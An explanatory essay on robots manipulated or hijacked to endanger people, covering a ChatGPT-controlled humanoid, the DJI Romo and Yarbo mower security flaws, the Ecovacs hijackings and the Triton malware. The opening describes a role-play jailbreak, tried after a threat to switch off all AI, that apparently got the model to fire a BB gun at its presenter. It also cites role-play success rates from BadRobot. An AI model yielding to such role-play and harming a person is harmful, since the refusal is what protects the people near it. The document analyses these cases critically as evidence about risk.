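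Howell first invited the robot to shoot him if it wanted to, and ChatGPT declined. He then said he would permanently switch off all AI unless it fired. ChatGPT declined again and added that its safety features could not be broken. Finally, he asked it to role-play a robot that would like to shoot him. ChatGPT agreed, and the video shows the robot cocking the gun and Howell being shot in the chest.

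Howell had permission to give the robot orders in person, and his wording took no expertise. The only visible safeguard was the model's refusal, which held against direct requests but failed at the first role-play. A certified force limit would have made no difference, because pulling a trigger takes very little force. But somebody had to connect ChatGPT to a humanoid robot that costs about £21,000 and put a gun in its hand, which a complete beginner could not do.

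The outcome is believable, since role-play worked most of the time on older models in the BadRobot experiments and about a fifth of the time on Google's newer robot model. But the video itself is weak evidence. Gamepressure's *ChatGPT gladly shoots a YouTuber, overriding safety protocols with minimal manipulation* reports viewers' complaint that the video never shows Howell and the robot in the same shot. The robot could have raised the gun in one take, and a person off camera could have shot Howell in another.

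Even if the robot did fire, the video does not show how many attempts came before. At a success rate of 22%, a film-maker would need four or five attempts on average to get the robot to fire, but a video of only the successful attempt would make it look as if the robot complied immediately.

The human helper weakens the video as evidence more than the editing does. PC Gamer reports that a person helped send commands to the robot but did not interfere with the AI's instructions. If that person passed ChatGPT's answers on to the motors, they could have stopped the shot and did not. It is also unclear whether ChatGPT issued a command to fire or only agreed in words. In BadRobot, a model's words and actions could contradict each other. The log of the model's output, an uncut recording and a count of failed takes would settle most of these questions.

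PC Gamer's writer suspects that the first murder by an AI on a civilian's orders is not far away. The demonstration is weak evidence for this because the presenter had told the model he was willing to be shot and had armed it with a BB gun.

### Seven thousand vacuum cleaners

Two months later, Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Barcelona who leads AI strategy at a holiday-rental company, accidentally gained access to thousands of other people's robot vacuums. He wanted to steer his new DJI Romo with a PlayStation controller, so he used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, to work out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the digital token that identified him as its owner. The servers accepted the same token for roughly 7,000 other robots, according to The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, published on 14 February 2026.

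Azdoufal demonstrated this to the reporter, Sean Hollister. Azdoufal's laptop listed 6,700 devices in 24 countries in nine minutes. He could tell from the serial number of a Romo that Hollister's colleague had reviewed that the robot was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left. He also produced an accurate floor plan of the home.

It is less certain that Azdoufal could drive other people's robots. He says he could steer them and see through their cameras, and that he tested this with a friend. DJI had blocked that kind of access by the time of the demonstration, so Hollister did not see it happen.

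The servers did not check that the person sending an order owned the robot that received it, so Azdoufal had no safeguard to defeat. He needed network access, a robot of his own and general technical skill, and he says he is not a security professional. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, concludes that AI coding tools make it much easier for people with less technical knowledge to exploit flaws. The case supports only the narrower claim that the assistant saved a software engineer the work of decoding an undocumented protocol, much as Alias Robotics' agent did for its operator. Anyone who decoded the protocol could exploit the flaw.

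DJI says it found the flaw itself in late January, but Azdoufal does not believe this. DJI released one update on 8 February and another on 10 February because the first had not reached all its servers. About half an hour before the demonstration, DJI had told The Verge that the problem was solved. In a later post, *Security and Continuous Improvement*, DJI says it found no evidence that anybody misused customers' data. DJI was more cautious in its statement to The Verge, attributing nearly all the suspicious activity to researchers but allowing for "a handful of potential exceptions".

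The post also lists three security certifications that the Romo holds, but these evidently did not ensure that DJI's servers checked which user owned which robot. Hollister reported in *DJI will pay $30K to the man who accidentally hacked 7,000 Romo* that DJI agreed in March to pay Azdoufal $30,000 for one of his discoveries. By then, the company had fixed a flaw that let people watch a Romo's video without its PIN. It expected to need up to another month to fix a more serious flaw, which The Verge had kept secret so that nobody could use it.

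A hijacked robot vacuum might trip someone on the stairs, but it can't do much else to injure an adult. The same kind of security flaw is far more dangerous in a heavier machine.

### A mower on a reporter's chest

Yarbo, a company in Shenzhen, sells a 200-pound (90 kg) garden robot for about $5,000. It drives on tank treads and takes attachments for mowing, trimming or clearing snow. Makris discovered that anyone with access to one robot could access all of them. Every robot had the same administrator password, and if an owner changed it, the next software update changed it back. Every robot also had a remote-access tunnel for Yarbo's support staff. Owners could not switch the tunnel off, and it came back if they deleted it.

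*A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower* describes a test that Makris joined by video call from Germany, nearly 6,000 miles away. The mower's owner, retired network architect Matt Petach, had given permission. Makris took control of the mower while it was idle and again while it was mowing, and he could see Hollister through its cameras. Hollister then lay down to see whether obstacle avoidance or anything else would stop the robot. The blades were off, and the mower approached in reverse so that its treads would touch him first. It climbed onto his chest and pinned him with about half its weight until Makris backed it away.

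No safeguard stopped the mower, but the test does not show why. The mower may have no sensor that recognises a person lying behind it, or its obstacle avoidance may not work in reverse or under manual control. The test did not cover the blades either. Hollister writes that an intruder could reprogram the robot to start them. Robotic mowers commonly have sensors that stop the blades when the machine lifts or tilts, but nobody checked whether this one would stop them as it climbed onto a body.

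Makris's most worrying claim, which is untested, is that an intruder can send a command that releases the mower's emergency stop button after someone presses it. If so, a person beside the mower could not count on the button to end an attack. The humanoid in Siemens's cell, by contrast, could not move again until a person reset the system.

A remote attacker also has to find somebody to hit. Yarbo's system made this easier by giving Makris each robot's position and camera images. It also gave Makris the owner's email address and Wi-Fi password. Hollister used one of the positions to find a mower in a garden in the Silicon Valley foothills, and its owner confirmed that the passwords were his. Hollister lay still on purpose, but an alert adult could probably get out of the way, so the people at most risk would be small children and anyone asleep on the grass.

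Makris is a specialist, but repeating the attack would have taken much less skill than discovering it. CISA's *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026) explains that Yarbo's phone app contained login details that were the same for every customer and easy to extract. Anyone who had them could send orders to any robot whose serial number they knew, and the company's data stream disclosed the serial numbers. Someone with general technical skill could probably have managed this. Markus Lassfolk of the security company Truesec reported these flaws to CISA. As of 11 June, CISA had received no reports of anyone exploiting them publicly.

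Makris published his findings on 7 May without giving Yarbo time to repair the flaws, because customer support had defended the remote access as a safe feature and he thought that only public embarrassment would change the company's mind. This put owners at some risk, since thousands of robots were still vulnerable when he published. It also got a response the next day, when co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann confirmed the main findings, apologised and said that Yarbo had temporarily cut off remote access, according to Hollister's *Here is Yarbo’s promise to fix the robot mower*.

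Yarbo first planned to keep the tunnel for its own staff. By the following Monday, Kohlmann had promised that owners would have it only if they chose to install it, as Hollister reported in *Yarbo says it will remove the intentional backdoor*. Yarbo has since announced that each robot and each customer now has separate login details instead of shared ones, and that customers can command only their own robots or those they have permission to use.

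These repairs restrict who can send the robot orders but don't change how it responds to them. If software can still release a pressed emergency stop, anyone with legitimate access, such as a relative who shares the owner's account, could release it too. An independent test of the button would be easy and would reveal more about the risk of injury than the rest of the repair list.

### Vacuum cleaners that chased a dog

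People with hostile motives had used this sort of access two years earlier. On 24 May 2024, someone took control of an Ecovacs Deebot X2 robot vacuum belonging to Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, and shouted racial slurs through its speaker. The same day, another Deebot chased a dog around a home in Los Angeles while a voice shouted abuse, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. Five days later, a third robot shouted obscenities at its owner in El Paso, Texas, until the owner unplugged it. The cases became widely known in October through *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (2024), a report by Australia's ABC News.

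The Verge's *Hackers took over robovacs to chase pets and yell slurs* (2024) reported that Ecovacs blamed the takeovers on "credential stuffing", in which intruders try usernames and passwords stolen from other websites, hoping that people have reused them. This requires no knowledge of robots, and ready-made programs automate most of it. If Ecovacs is right, this is the clearest case of people without robotics expertise maliciously controlling strangers' robots. But nobody has publicly identified the attackers, so their skills are unknown.

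Another possible explanation is that the attacker used a poorly protected PIN and a Bluetooth flaw in the same model. Researchers had reported both to Ecovacs, and then to a hacking conference, before the hijackings. ABC's reporters took over a nearby robot by Bluetooth, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*. Bluetooth alone is an unlikely route for these attacks, because the attacker would have had to be near homes in Minnesota and Los Angeles on the same day. An internet login followed by a weak PIN check is a more likely explanation.

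The account password did not keep the attackers out. The physical harm was limited because the robots were small and weak, which an intruder cannot change over the internet. The attackers used the wheels and the speaker to frighten people, and possibly the camera to watch them. The camera especially disturbed Swenson, because his youngest children took showers in the room where he kept the robot. He moved the robot to the garage.

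### What it took to attack a safety controller

None of these home robots is known to have had a separate safety controller that an intruder had to overcome. The best-known attack on safety controllers took place in a chemical plant and required far more resources than hacking these robots did.

In 2017, intruders used the Triton malware to attack the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The controllers, made by Schneider Electric, shut equipment down when they detect dangerous conditions. In an indictment published in 2022, American prosecutors charged Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a Russian defence ministry research institute, and unnamed accomplices. They allege that the malware was meant to make the plant operate unsafely while appearing normal, which would have let the intruders damage it and injure people nearby.

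FireEye, a security company that investigated, later reported that the intruders had been inside the target's networks for almost a year before they reached the computer that programs the safety controllers. They had worked out an undocumented communication protocol and written their own software to use it. They also exploited a flaw in the controllers unknown to the manufacturer. Someone at the plant had left the controllers' key switch in the position that allows program changes, which unintentionally helped the intruders.

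The attack failed because the intruders caused a fault while tampering with the controllers. These controllers run three processors in parallel and compare their results. When the processors failed a check that their program code matched, the controllers shut equipment down, as designed. The plant had two emergency shutdowns in 2017, and the investigation of the second uncovered the malware. Nobody was hurt.

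The safeguard worked partly by luck, because better-written malware might have passed the check. But the design meant that an error by the attackers shut down the plant, which cost it money and brought in investigators. An intruder who makes a mistake with a robot vacuum or mower will probably just see the robot ignore the command, and can try again. A robot that stops for no obvious reason also attracts much less attention than a petrochemical plant that shuts down.

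Triton would also have needed a further step to injure anyone. Disabling a safety controller does not create a dangerous pressure or temperature, so the intruders would have had to cause one through the plant's ordinary control system or wait for an accident. The Yarbo mower was itself the hazard, and Makris could move it through the same connection that gave him control.

### No confirmed deliberate injury

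| Case | Who did it, and why | Access | Expertise | What happened to the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsideAI humanoid | Presenter, for a video | At the machine | None for the wording | Refusal held, then apparently failed |
| DJI Romo | Owner, by accident | Network | General technical skill, with an AI assistant | No safeguard tested; ownership check missing |
| Yarbo mower | Researcher, in an agreed test | Network | Specialist to find, general technical skill to repeat | Nothing stopped the mower; emergency stop untested |
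| Ecovacs vacuums | Unknown people, to harass | Network | Unknown, possibly none | Login failed; small size limited harm |
| Triton | Team linked to a state institute | Network | Specialist | Safety controllers shut equipment down |

None of these cases led to a reported physical injury to an unwilling person. There also appears to be no confirmed public case of someone deliberately injuring a person through a hijacked or manipulated robot. That conclusion is based on news reports, security notices and research papers, not a systematic review of accident records, so an obscure case may exist.

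Two incidents come close to being cases of a non-expert making a robot harm a person. At the GEEKCon event, a hacked humanoid robot punched a mannequin. In July 2016, police in Dallas deliberately killed a gunman with an explosive carried by a bomb-disposal robot, but they were operating their own robot and the explosive did the harm, so they did not have to get past any safeguard.

Some of the most dramatic stories are false. Czopek (2023), in *Video of robot attacking people is computer-generated parody*, traced a viral claim that four military robots had killed 29 people in a Japanese laboratory. The claim came from a speaker who cited an anonymous source in 2018. The accompanying Facebook video was made with motion capture and computer graphics.

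Incident databases do not give a reliable count. *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classifies the Yarbo test as an event that directly led to harm, although the reporter under the mower had volunteered. The entry, labelled as AI-generated, also says that the researcher was lying in the mower's path, when he was in Germany. The AI Incident Database describes the three Ecovacs hijackings in a single timeline. Counting entries would therefore give one incident for the test on a consenting reporter and perhaps only one for the hijackings, which had victims in three households.

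The lack of confirmed injuries suggests that few people have wanted to hurt somebody this way. Ways to change the safety settings of Universal Robots arms have been public since 2017, and of MiR's mobile robots since 2020 at the latest, so if many people had wanted to, a case would probably have come to light by now. Most people who intend violence have simpler means, and an attacker already standing next to the victim gains little from using a robot. A robot is mainly useful for attacking from a distance or passing an attack off as an accident.

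The record of incidents is a poor measure of how hard such an attack would be, because few people have had both the ability to carry one out and access to a dangerous robot. If ten people had learned how to take over a fleet of heavy robots, and each had a one-in-four chance of using it to hurt someone, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of them did. The 11,000 Yarbo machines that nobody is known to have misused should not be counted as 11,000 separate tests, since a single intruder could have reached them all.

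Most robots in use are factory arms that few outsiders can reach, and humanoids in homes are still rare. Past records therefore provide little evidence about language-driven robots that will take orders from any visitor.

Some attacks may have happened without anybody recognising them. If an employee raised a robot's speed limit and a colleague was hurt a month later, investigators might well blame a shortcut rather than sabotage. The Ecovacs owners knew something was wrong because they heard shouting from their vacuum cleaners. Even so, ABC reported the hijackings more than four months after they happened, so an attack from the autumn of 2026 might not be public yet.

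Better records would help with some of this. The Machinery Regulation will require new machines to collect evidence that could reveal a loosened limit. That evidence would not reveal a harmful request to a language-driven robot unless the maker also kept the conversation and the camera images, which owners have the most reason not to want stored, as Swenson's case shows.
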